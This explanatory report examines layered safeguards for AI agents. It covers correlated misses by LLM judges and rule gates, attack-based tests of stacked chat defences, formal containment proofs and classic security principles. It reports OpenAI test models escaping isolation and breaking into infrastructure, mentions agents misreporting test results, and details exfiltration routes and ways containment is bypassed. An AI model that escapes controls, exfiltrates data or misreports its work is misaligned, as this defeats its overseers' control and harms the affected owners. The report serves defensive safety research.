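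Yang found five conclusions that changed depending on whether referrals counted as catches, and each time counting them favoured the judge that referred most often. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 harmful actions that all three Anthropic judges had missed, but eight of those were only referrals. Half of the apparent advantage of mixing vendors also disappeared when referrals were not counted.

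Which count is right depends on whether a person reads the referrals, and Yang had no data on that. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the hired testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Reviewers who did as badly would stop about six of the 47 referred actions, which would give GPT-5.5 a miss rate of 8.8%. A reviewer who sees only actions that a judge has flagged would probably do better than someone who approves routine requests all day, but a company can't assume that reviewers will stop every referred action.

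### How firm the result for rules and judges is

Only seven actions got past both the rules and Opus, so the true joint miss rate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice the rate the product rule predicts.

Yang also tested whether the errors are independent or nearly so. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules also miss, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules catch. A ratio of 1 means no link. A pair passed if Yang could conclude with enough confidence that its ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four rule-judge pairs passed, and with the data available, three of them could not have passed even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. Yang therefore states that the study detected no link but did not establish independence.

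Combining the three collections also exaggerates how much the rules and the judges fail on different things, because part of the difference lies between subject areas. The rules made 46 of their 75 misses on the third collection, where the judges missed very few actions. When Yang compared actions only with others from the same collection, the estimated odds ratios for the four rule pairs rose from between 0.7 and 2.2 to between 1.7 and 4.0. None of these differs significantly from 1, but all four are now above 1, which suggests shared misses. On the second collection alone, the rule pairs were worth 1.66 to 1.82 layers, which is more than any pair of judges on the same actions but less than two.

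All three collections and the rule list come from Yang's own project. To check the result elsewhere, Yang ran the rules and the three Anthropic judges on 558 risky command-line scripts that another team had assembled. With warnings and referrals counted as misses, the rules missed 431 scripts and the judges missed between 336 and 407. Pairs of the rules and a judge scored a little under halfway from complete overlap to independence, and pairs of judges scored between 11% and 19% of the way. A judge was again better paired with the rules than with another judge, but here the product rule would have understated how often both gates miss the same script, for both kinds of pair.

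The difference between the two kinds of pair held up when Yang collected the Anthropic judges' verdicts again with every model version fixed, although the judges' individual error rates changed a great deal. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions where the newer Sonnet 5 had missed 95, but it also raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with Sonnet 5's four. Pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules paired with a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. The overlap between two gates' errors may therefore be more stable than either gate's error rate.

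Repeating the study also showed that a company could test one judge for its gate and unknowingly run another, most often on the actions it worries about most. Yang had asked for Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign was a field in the log that named the model. The switch affected 79% of the harmful actions in the third collection and 32% of those in the first.

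The study also does not explain why the judges' errors overlap. Judges can fail together without sharing a flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Yang tried to estimate how much of the overlap this accounts for, and the estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other gates were used to measure difficulty and how referrals were counted. The data pointed away from another explanation, that disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fool all the judges at once. Two judges jointly missed disguised actions less often than plain ones, but the counts were small, with at most three joint misses of disguised actions for any pair.

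An owner who doesn't know why the judges' errors overlap can't tell whether the overlap will go away. Showing the judges more context might help if the errors overlap because some actions are hard for anyone to judge from their text alone, but it might not if they overlap because all the judges learned from similar data.

### Seven layers against an attacker

Yang's actions were fixed in advance. An earlier study looked for the same overlap while an attacker worked against each defence, although it concerned chat models rather than agents. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, put seven defences around a small open model and tried to make it answer 100 harmful requests:

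- two filters that look for unnatural text;
- two probes that read the model's internal activity;
- a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers;
- an added prompt that encourages refusal;
- a method that garbles several copies of the request and takes the majority response.

A program attacked each defence separately by breeding and recombining fluent prompts until one worked.

The first version of the study reported a positive correlation for all fifteen pairs it could measure, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. The two probes had the strongest correlation. One failed on 68% of the requests and the other on 60%. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to fail on 41% of the requests, but both failed on 58%.

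A revised version, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, withdraws much of the original interpretation. It reports that the attacks on different defences could use the same sequence of random numbers. When neither defence interfered with the search, the program repeated the same steps and arrived at the same prompts, which made the two defences appear to share a weakness.

With that fixed, φ for the fifteen pairs without the guard model ran from 0.49 to 0.65. But Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked the model several times with no defence, and those runs agreed with one another at an average φ of 0.62. The most closely linked pair of defences exceeded that by only 0.026, well within the scatter between runs. Most of the apparent link arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Accounting for this removed 71% of the average correlation.

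So the defences did not fail independently, but the experiment can't show that any two of them share a blind spot of their own. Yang had noted that the judges' correlations were about as large as those in the first version of this study, but after the revision that similarity is weak support. Yang's result doesn't have the same fault, because the judges all read identical texts and no search was involved.

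The revision also reversed a finding about the stack as a whole. In the first version, the researchers removed the guard model and attacked the other six layers together. Separate tests of the layers had suggested that the attack would succeed on 19% of requests, but it succeeded on none. A company that read only this version would have concluded that testing layers separately is the cautious choice, because it overestimated the risk. In the revised version, separate tests suggested 47%, but the attack succeeded on 57%. The filters' thresholds had also changed, so no single change explains the reversal.

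Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the revised gap to the layers changing one another's behaviour, but that can't be the whole explanation. Separate tests of the two text filters predicted a joint failure rate of 65%, while the direct attack on the pair reached 72%. One of these filters blocked none of 800 attack prompts and the other blocked seven, so there was hardly any blocking behaviour to change. Chance in the attack search is a more likely cause, because the same attack on the same request sometimes works and sometimes fails. Counting only the requests where two separate attacks both worked therefore treats some chance failures as successful defences, even though a real attacker could try again.

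The guard model was the only layer that made a large difference, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% of requests with no defence to 3%. A second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote its own requests after reading the replies, got past the guard 19% of the time, although it tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first attack. The two attacks also broke the guard on mostly different requests. A joint miss rate measured with one attack on a stack that contains this guard could therefore be several times too low for another.

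Stacking all seven layers also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The bare model refused 8 of 100 such requests, and 60 were refused by at least one of the seven versions with a single layer. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single-layer version had refused. The layers clearly interacted here, since two of them change what the model generates and others then take the result as input.

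These experiments used two models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each, far weaker than the models that run agents in 2026. The attack succeeded so rarely on the model that refused more readily that most of the correlations could not be measured. The method works only when defences fail fairly often, so it is least informative about defences that rarely fail, which companies would prefer to buy.

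### Why two language models make the same mistakes

Language models' errors also overlap outside security. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 difficult questions, most with ten possible answers. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. Chance can't explain this, because even if each model had independently missed 70% of the questions, we would expect all of them to miss only about 0.02 questions in common.

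Models that all get a question wrong could still choose different answers from the nine wrong ones. If they chose at random, about 23% of the models would pick the most popular wrong answer. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, in which case the models that agreed were right. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 160 questions themselves are weak evidence about current models.

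*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at which models make the same errors. Two versions of Meta's Llama, one built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors, even though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A buyer who picks judges from two companies may therefore get two that make nearly the same errors, as Yang's DeepSeek results also suggest.

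The same paper found that the more accurate models are, the more often they agree when they are wrong. If that carries over to gates, two highly accurate judges will each miss few actions, but they may miss largely the same ones.

The comparison with gates has a limit, though. On a test with ten options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so these researchers measured whether wrong answers match. A gate can miss a harmful action in only one way, by letting it through. A stack's protection depends on how often both gates miss the same action, and a high rate of agreement on shared errors doesn't show how many shared errors there are. Yang's counts are therefore more useful to an agent's owner than either of these broader studies.

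### An older test with antivirus software

Security researchers asked a similar question about antivirus products well before agents existed. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) examined how much detection improves when a defender runs several different products. In theory it should improve, but designers had few figures for the size of the gain.

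The data were 1,599 malicious programs that decoy computers had collected over 178 days. An online service scanned each program with the detection engines of 32 products. In *Diversity for Security*, a follow-up paper from 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that the earlier analysis suggested significant gains from combining products. The same team remarked in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that industries routinely prescribe diverse layers although empirical evidence that diversity works is rare.

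This is a more hopeful precedent than the pairs of model judges. The engines tested relied on signatures, which are descriptions of known malicious programs. Different companies write different signatures, so one product may well catch what another misses. In that respect, the engines resemble several rule lists written by different people, a combination that Yang didn't test at full strength. The gains also came from malware that was already circulating, so they can't show what happens when an attacker runs a new program through all 32 products before releasing it.

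### The pair nobody has measured

Every layer in Yang's study is a gate that reads the text of an action. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often a prevention gate and a containment layer fail on the same action. Yang reviewed designs such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, along with several systems that screen prompts, outputs or actions, and found none that reported how errors at one enforcement point relate to errors at another.

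Results for the rule list may not apply to a sandbox, although both are deterministic and neither consults a language model. The rules and the judges both take a line of text as input, while a sandbox responds to what a command does when it runs. This is a reason to expect a sandbox's errors to overlap with the judges' errors even less than the rules' errors do. However, Yang tested only pattern lists against chat models, and warns that these two types of gate don't establish a general trend in which less similar mechanisms overlap less.

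The overlap between a judge and a sandbox would also be harder to measure. Yang's judges could assess a dangerous command without anyone running it. A sandbox acts only when a program tries to open a file or a connection, so the researchers would have to run each of the 560 harmful actions in a realistic environment and then decide whether it had done damage. The result would depend on how the owner had set up that environment. If the coding agent's sandbox permits uploads to a popular package registry, a command that publishes the credential file there may look routine to the judge and also get through the sandbox. If the owner permits only downloads, the sandbox blocks the same command, which changes the overlap between the two layers without any change to the judge.

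## When is a containment layer a guarantee rather than another estimate?

If no command could get through the sandbox, nobody would need to measure how often a gate and the sandbox miss the same command. A clean test record can't establish that no command can get through, so an owner has to know what evidence could.

### Three strengths of claim

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks safety claims by the situations they cover. An empirical claim covers only the cases someone has tried. A distributional claim gives a failure rate for cases that follow an assumed distribution. A universal claim covers every action the agent could emit.

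Suppose a tester runs 1,000 harmful commands in the coding agent's sandbox and none does damage. The empirical claim is that the sandbox stopped those 1,000 commands. CrowdStrike's record of no escapes so far supports the same kind of claim. If the tester drew the commands independently from a fixed distribution, the result also supports the distributional claim that, with 95% confidence, the sandbox misses fewer than 0.3% of commands from that distribution. An attacker draws commands from a different distribution, so the 0.3% bound doesn't apply to attacks.

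Distributional claims that are calculated rather than sampled can also depend on independence. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) criticises earlier frameworks for assuming that the basic facts behind a decision are independent. In an agent's environment they usually aren't, because the state of the environment and the outputs of tools affect one another.

Testing can't establish a claim about every possible command, because there are more than 10^197 commands of 100 characters alone. An engineer can instead reason about the program that opens connections. If that program has only one instruction that opens connections, and runs it only after finding the destination on the list, then no command can open a connection to a destination that isn't on the list. The number of possible commands doesn't matter, because this reasoning doesn't depend on what the command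 is.

Moon and Varshney rank alignment training at the distributional level at best, and ordinary sandboxes at the empirical level, alongside red teaming. An operating system applies its file rules to every program, not just the ones somebody tested, but the belief that it applies them correctly rests on testing.

If a universal claim about containment holds, containment doesn't need to be independent of prevention within the claim's scope. A sandbox that stops every command that would cause a harm its policy forbids also stops the ones the gate misses. The joint miss rate for those harms is therefore zero, whatever the gate's miss rate or the correlation between the layers.

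The doubt moves to the assumptions behind the claim. Let q be the probability that at least one of them is false. For any one harmful command,

chance of damage ≤ q × (chance that the gate misses the command when an assumption is false)

If q is 1% and the gate misses 10%, the limit is 0.1%. This assumes that the gate fails independently of the sandbox's assumptions. But if an assumption is false because an intruder has stolen an administrator's password, the same intruder may have switched off the gate, which raises the limit to 1%.

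A miss rate of 1% means that one harmful command in a hundred gets through, whereas a q of 1% means that about one company in a hundred with such a boundary has a hole in it, which stays open until somebody closes it. The other companies are safe from the forbidden harms. An owner can lower q by checking the assumptions, without predicting what commands an attacker will try.

### The conditions for a guarantee

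Most of the conditions date from the 1970s, when organisations began to let many people share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined the security of such sharing for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to use the same machine at once. The difficult case was a malicious user who could write programs, because that user could look for flaws in the operating system from the inside. An agent with a command line has much the same access.

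Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs against the permissions of the program's user. Its implementation must be tamper-proof, must always run, and must be small enough to analyse and test. He described it as a device for "containment of programs in execution". He warned that it isn't a complete model of security, since someone still has to decide who may do what. For an agent, that decision means the policy itself must meet two more conditions.

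#### Every effect passes through the boundary

Complete mediation requires every effect an agent can have to pass through the control. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

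The coding agent's sandbox restricts the commands that the agent runs. Suppose the agent also has a tool that fetches web pages and runs outside the sandbox. The tool can contact the stranger's server even though no command can, so the list of permitted destinations no longer guarantees where data goes. For the guarantee to hold, the owner has to apply the list to the tool's traffic too, and the sandbox has to close any open connection to a destination that the developer removes from the list.

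*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) likewise treats a check on an agent's requests as complete only if isolation leaves the agent no other way to act. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) instead places a broker program between the agent and a cloud account. The account rejects changes from anyone who lacks the broker's credentials, so an agent that gets around the broker still can't change anything in it.

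If an agent's permissions depend on what it has read, its reads may need a check too. In the formal model of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the monitor therefore decides on each read of untrusted material as well as on each request.

#### The agent cannot alter the enforcement

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this condition with a simple piece of hardware that protects its own settings as well as users' data. It compares every memory address a program uses with two stored numbers, which mark where the program's own memory starts and how long it is. A program that could change those numbers could read anything in memory, so the processor lets them change only while one extra bit is on. An ordinary program can turn that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor, the trusted core of the operating system, at a fixed entry point.

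The same issue arises if the coding agent's list of permitted destinations is in a project folder that the agent can edit. The sandbox could then apply the list perfectly and still let the keys out, because the agent could add a destination first. The list has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write, and so does any script that starts the sandbox. This is one reason NVIDIA advises preventing the agent from editing configuration files, even when it can edit the rest of its project.

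A rule in the agent's instructions fails this condition because planted text can override it. The check has to be outside the model, but *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that this may not be enough. If the check is another model, it still reads text that the agent controls.

#### The policy concerns things the boundary can observe

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterised exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. According to the summary by Basin et al. (2012), only safety properties qualify. Whether a run complies must depend only on the sequence of actions in that run, and once the program has violated the policy, no later action can make the run compliant. The monitor can enforce such a policy by stopping the program just before an action that would violate it.

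"Never connect to a destination off the list" is a policy of this kind. So is "upload nothing after opening the credential file", as long as the monitor records what the agent has opened. "Repair the database eventually" is not, because an agent that hasn't repaired it yet may still do so. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds a related tension in practice: systems that block unsafe actions don't automatically ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

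The policy "what the agent sends must not depend on the keys" doesn't qualify either. To check whether a run complies, a monitor would have to compare it with a run in which the keys were different, but it sees only one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies these limits to agents and concludes that guardrails that monitor execution cannot enforce some restrictions on the purpose for which an agent uses data. The owner can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on uploads after the agent opens the credential file. FIDES does something similar with its labels. The ban also blocks uploads unrelated to the keys.

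Later researchers widened the class of enforceable policies. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) cites monitors that can suppress an action and reinsert it later, which lets them enforce more policies than monitors that can only stop the program. But no monitor at the edge of a sandbox can determine whether the code the agent writes is good. If the coding agent puts a security flaw into the project, the sandbox allows it because the agent is permitted to write to that folder.

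#### Permitted actions are harmless in combination

The coding agent is allowed to read the credential file, so permission to upload packages to a public registry would also let it publish the keys. The guarantee therefore has to hold for sequences of actions.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, studied an early form of this problem. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The program could write to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also encode the data in the bill for its services, or in how heavily it loads the computer. Lampson called the load a covert channel, a path not intended for communication. He doubted that any rigorous method could identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

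The simplest rule that ensures confinement is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. Lampson dismissed it as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak data. His next rule allows a confined program to call others if each is either trusted or also confined. The coding agent calls the company's cloud service when it tests the project. If that service can send emails, the agent may be able to use it to email the keys to a stranger, even though every connection from the sandbox goes to a permitted destination.

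Checking every combination of actions is impractical, since 50 permitted actions allow more than 300 million sequences of five. It is easier to find a condition that is true at the start and that no permitted action can make false. For example, if the sandbox starts without a copy of the keys and no permitted action can bring one in, then no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can send the keys out. If the keys have to be inside, the monitor must keep a record of earlier actions. *Tether* (2026) is one attempt to build a verified policy engine that keeps such a record.

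For covert channels, Lampson suggested that the supervisor could control everything the program puts into them, for instance by slowing the program down. This may take a lot of resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how much data the channels can carry instead. How well that works depends on the size of the secret. A 40-character key with 64 possibilities for each character contains 240 bits, so a channel that carries one bit per second would leak it in four minutes but would need over 250 years to leak a one-gigabyte database.

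#### The trusted base is small, and prevention does not share it

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Anderson found the operating systems of his day far too large to serve as a trusted base. They had more than 100,000 instructions, and nearly all of their code ran with full privileges, so a mistake almost anywhere could give a malicious user control. He recommended moving the security functions into a small kernel that engineers could examine on its own.

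Saltzer and Schroeder add that testing can't replace such an examination, because normal users don't try to open files they have no right to open, so a hole in the protection can go unnoticed for years. Someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if it is small. They also recommend listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. If the coding agent's list of permitted destinations omits a site by mistake, the developer soon notices that something doesn't work, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden destinations would probably go unnoticed.

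Designers of agent systems have started to state their trusted bases. *AgentKernel* (2026) lists its own kernel, three adapters, some cryptography and a subsystem based on eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel. An owner who relies on that subsystem must also trust the Linux kernel, which is much larger than anything Anderson had in mind.

A guarantee doesn't require the trusted base to be separate from prevention, because the boundary holds if everything in the base works. Separation matters when something in the base fails. If the same program judges the coding agent's commands and enforces the list of destinations, one fault can disable both. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough to defeat the protection. A company could apply this by giving different administrators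 control of the gate and the sandbox.

### Proving a boundary for every action

Universal claims about agents had mostly been argued on paper. In a May 2026 paper, Moon (Enclave Intelligence) and Varshney (Stony Brook University) turned one into a proof that a computer can check. They call the method containment verification and believe it is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions.

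The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about programs. It represents the language model as an empty procedure that returns a value of type Action, which lists the kinds of request the framework accepts. Because the procedure is empty, the proof has to hold for any value of that type, returned at any moment. It therefore doesn't depend on the model's training or intentions.

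The proof compares two descriptions of the framework, a simple abstract model and a detailed one of how it operates. In each, a step starts in a state s, takes an action a from the language model, emits an event e at the boundary, and ends in a new state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) specifies which steps are acceptable. If the framework rejects an action, it emits an event that has no effect. The detailed description refines the abstract one if three things are true:

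1. Their initial states match.
2. For every step of the detailed description from a matching state, the abstract one has a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state.
3. Whenever the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the detailed step obeys the detailed policy.

The theorem has two premises. The abstract model must obey its policy for every possible sequence of actions, and the detailed description must refine the abstract model. If both hold, the detailed description obeys its own policy at every step, whatever produces the actions.

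This holds because every run of the detailed description has a counterpart in the abstract model with exactly the same actions, since its initial state and each later step have a match there. The abstract model satisfies its policy for all sequences, including this one. By the third requirement, the result also holds at each step of the original run.

This result covers only events in the description. To extend it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney assume that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the Action interface and appears as an event in the description. They call this assumption effect exclusivity, which is another name for complete mediation.

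#### The PocketFlow case

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps. The interface they verified has four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent can read only files in its workspace, call only tools on a list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

Language models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, and Dafny checked them. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two example agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Each run used between 1.6 million and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny also translated the verified program into Python. In a test with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

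A language model that writes its own specification might just describe what the code already does, making the proof worthless. To prevent this, the step that wrote the safety property had no access to the code. Automatic checks then required the specification to be valid Dafny and the proof to fail both when its main content was missing and when a model had planted a plausible error in it.

These checks missed an important failure. The document-retrieving agent keeps a list of the documents it has read, but the researchers' template had no place for one. Without the code, the model used the template's list of tool calls instead and proved that every document on it was permitted. For comparison, the researchers also gave the model the code. It then identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty, so the property "every tool call on the list is permitted" was true because the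 list never contained any calls. Dafny accepted the proof and all three checks passed, though the proof did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

A proof like this about the coding agent could establish that every recorded connection goes to a permitted destination only because the description it relies on never records a connection. Someone who understands the agent therefore has to read the policy and check whether it could ever be violated.

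#### What still has to be trusted

After the proof, the trusted base no longer includes the language model, its training or its prompts. It still includes the policy, the matching between the two descriptions, effect exclusivity, Dafny's checker and compiler, and the small piece of code that converts the model's raw output into a value of type Action.

The file rule shows how much can depend on whether a description matches the real system. In the paper's appendix, the rule requires only that the text of each recorded path start with the workspace's path. But a name inside the workspace can be a shortcut to a file elsewhere on the computer, so unless something else resolves shortcuts first, the agent could read a file outside the workspace without breaking the rule as written.

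As Moon and Varshney emphasise, the proof also establishes less when the interface is broader. If the permitted tools include a general command line, the proof shows that the agent calls only permitted tools, but it does not cover what the commands do. The coding agent as it stands would therefore still depend on the sandbox underneath for most of its protection. A stronger proof would require the owner to replace the command line with narrow tools, as CaMeL and similar designs also require.

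### What the proof leaves out

Moon and Varshney exclude faults in the Python runtime, the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware. Their description of the framework also omits timing, side channels and concurrency, so Lampson's covert channels remain open. They compare these gaps to the exclusion of hardware faults from the 2009 proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel.

The guarantees also don't cover anything that depends on what text means. The coding agent could tell the developer that all the tests passed when they didn't. It could describe a dangerous change as routine, or persuade the developer to copy the keys into a message. In each case the agent only replies to the user, which the policy has to allow if the agent is to be useful. The developer then does the damage, using permissions that the boundary doesn't restrict.

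*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) draws a similar line between structural integrity and semantic safety. Fixed software can verify, for instance, that an agent's output has the right format and that an independent check took place. Learned models judge whether the content is harmful or appropriate, and they can raise an alarm but don't make the final decision. The paper supports its design with what it calls correctness arguments, "not formal proofs".

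Plenty of work falls between tests and proofs. *Right to History* (2026) presents a kernel for recording and limiting what agents do, and states that its safety depends on the kernel's code being correct. The kernel is written in Rust, a language that rules out whole classes of memory errors, but the paper leaves a machine-checked proof to future work. Such a paper gives an owner a useful list of assumptions to examine, but no reason to think that they are all true.

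### Sandboxes and virtual machines

Companies that deploy agents mostly use boundaries that nobody has proved in this way. Moon and Varshney describe Docker, Podman, Bubblewrap and Firecracker as audited rather than formally verified. Docker, Podman and Bubblewrap normally confine a program with features of the Linux kernel, which the program shares with the rest of the computer. Firecracker runs virtual machines, each with its own kernel, on a hypervisor, the software that divides the real computer among them.

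| Boundary | What it limits | Evidence that it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on a shared kernel | Access to files, the network and other programs | Audits, tests and experience | A flaw in the kernel or sandbox; wrong settings |
| Virtual machine | Everything that runs inside the simulated computer | Audits, tests and experience | A flaw in the hypervisor or hardware; careless sharing of folders or networks |
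| Verified PocketFlow | Actions that pass through its interface | A machine-checked proof, plus tests of the compiled program | An effect outside the interface; an incomplete policy; a flaw in the software or hardware below |

Unlike the verified framework, sandboxes and virtual machines apply to free-form commands, which is a large advantage. The framework gives a stronger guarantee, but over a much smaller set of actions. Moon and Varshney recommend using both, with the framework preventing forbidden effects and the sandbox limiting the damage if there is a bug underneath.

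A virtual machine usually has the smaller trusted base of the two ordinary boundaries, because a flaw in the kernel inside it doesn't by itself give the agent control of the real computer. Anderson already considered virtual machines a suitable basis for secure systems, but worried that they would make sharing too difficult. Sharing is also a problem for the coding agent, which needs the project folder and a network connection. Each thing the owner shares with the virtual machine adds to the trusted base.

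The record of ordinary boundaries justifies some caution. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) reports a search of a public database of security flaws, in which every major sandbox and virtualisation product examined had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. The search is old, and vendors have since fixed those flaws. But in April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade and let an ordinary program gain full control of the computer.

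These flaws don't translate into a miss rate. Saltzer and Schroeder considered measuring a protection mechanism by its work factor, the effort needed to get past it. This is easy for a short password, because the defender can count the possibilities an attacker would have to try. To get past a well-built boundary, an attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes. An owner who assigns the coding agent's sandbox a miss rate of 1% is therefore probably guessing, unless the number comes from tests of a known kind of mistake, such as commands that the settings allow by accident.

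### What a more capable agent changes

A proof over all actions remains valid when the owner installs a more capable model, as long as the interface and the policy stay the same. The new model may choose actions that the old one never would have, but they come from the same set.

A sandbox's test record depends on which agents were tested. Suppose a sandbox has a flaw that an older agent would find once in 100,000 runs. A thousand test runs with that agent would have a 99% chance of showing no escape. If a newer agent can find the flaw in one run out of ten, it will probably escape within the first ten runs. The older agent's clean record therefore doesn't predict whether the same sandbox will contain the newer one. Babcock and colleagues expected a more extreme form of this problem and saw no reason to think that any of the products they examined would withstand an intelligence greater than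 a human's.

Moon and Varshney also argue that the assumptions behind their proof don't weaken as models improve, because those assumptions concern ordinary code. This is only partly right. The owner's choice of model doesn't affect whether the code contains a mistake, but a more capable agent is more likely to find and exploit one. An agent that knows about the verified interface also has good reason to look for a way around it.

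The proof still has an advantage, because the chance of damage can't exceed q, the probability that an assumption is false, however capable the agent becomes. That limit is useful only if q is small. A careful reviewer may be able to make q small for a short policy and a narrow interface. But Copy Fail suggests that an owner should assume a whole Linux kernel has further flaws that nobody has found. In that case q is close to one, and the sandbox protects the keys only while finding a flaw is too difficult for the agent inside it.

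## What have failures of deployed containment shown?

Most of the best-documented failures of deployed containment happened through something the boundary allowed, such as an approved destination or a shared service. The designers had assumed these were harmless.

### Data that left through an approved destination

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to destinations on an approved list. The list was supposed to keep files in the user's shared folder from reaching outsiders. It had to include Anthropic's online service, because Cowork can't run without it.

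An outside party showed Anthropic that this one entry was enough to let files out. Planted instructions could make the agent send files from the folder to a stranger's account at Anthropic. Anthropic says the sandbox worked perfectly. It checked the destination, found it on the list and let the files through.

The failed assumption was that a destination is either safe or unsafe. A large online service does many things for many customers, so an agent allowed to contact it may also be able to use it on a stranger's behalf. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on a list of allowed destinations as permission to use every function available there. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, likewise separates whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. In its example, a gym's agent had permissions that controlled which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could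 act on.

Anthropic added a program inside the virtual machine that forwards requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session's own credential. The check had to go there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. This closes the reported gap, but the check is on the agent's side of the boundary, so an agent with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with it.

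The coding agent's sandbox has the same weakness if its list includes a package registry or code-hosting site where strangers can open accounts.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

When a developer opens a project folder, Claude Code prompts them to confirm that they trust the folder. Nothing in it should take effect until they confirm. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that broke this rule. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before showing the prompt, and those settings could make it run code.

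Anthropic had assumed that nothing dangerous could happen before the request for human approval appeared. That assumption conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which explicitly covers start-up. Prevention couldn't help either, because the model hadn't proposed any action for its training or the action checks to stop, and the request for approval came too late.

Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the developer accepts the folder. This does not protect a tired developer who accepts every folder. Anthropic advises other companies to treat a newly opened project, its configuration and connections from the same computer as cautiously as requests from the internet.

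### Custom parts and long-tested parts

Anthropic concludes from its failures that the weakest layer is often the one a company built itself. Its products rely on standard hypervisors, on gVisor, which stands between a container and the computer's kernel, and on seccomp, a Linux feature that limits the requests a program can make to the kernel. All of these held, and skilled attackers had been testing them since long before agents existed. Anthropic had written the destination filter that failed.

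The three start-up flaws fit this lesson because they were in Claude Code's own start-up routine. The approved-destination case fits it less well because the mistake was in the policy. A filter with decades of testing would have let the same files through if Anthropic had given it the same list of approved destinations. No long-tested product comes with a policy for Cowork, so Anthropic had to decide what counts as a legitimate upload, and the remedy was therefore another custom component.

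A few failures at one company can't show how much safer long-tested parts are in general. The part that failed at OpenAI in 2026 was another company's commercial product.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

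OpenAI ran the evaluation without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviewer that protect its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual prompt and surrounding software. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way, but better evidence about containment, which is supposed to hold when prevention is missing.

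#### The permitted route out had wider access

Each test run had its own container, and some runs needed to install software packages. OpenAI hosted Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, for the agents to use so that the containers would not connect directly to public websites. According to OpenAI's technical report, this arrangement was meant to limit uncontrolled traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations and make it clear which agent had done what.

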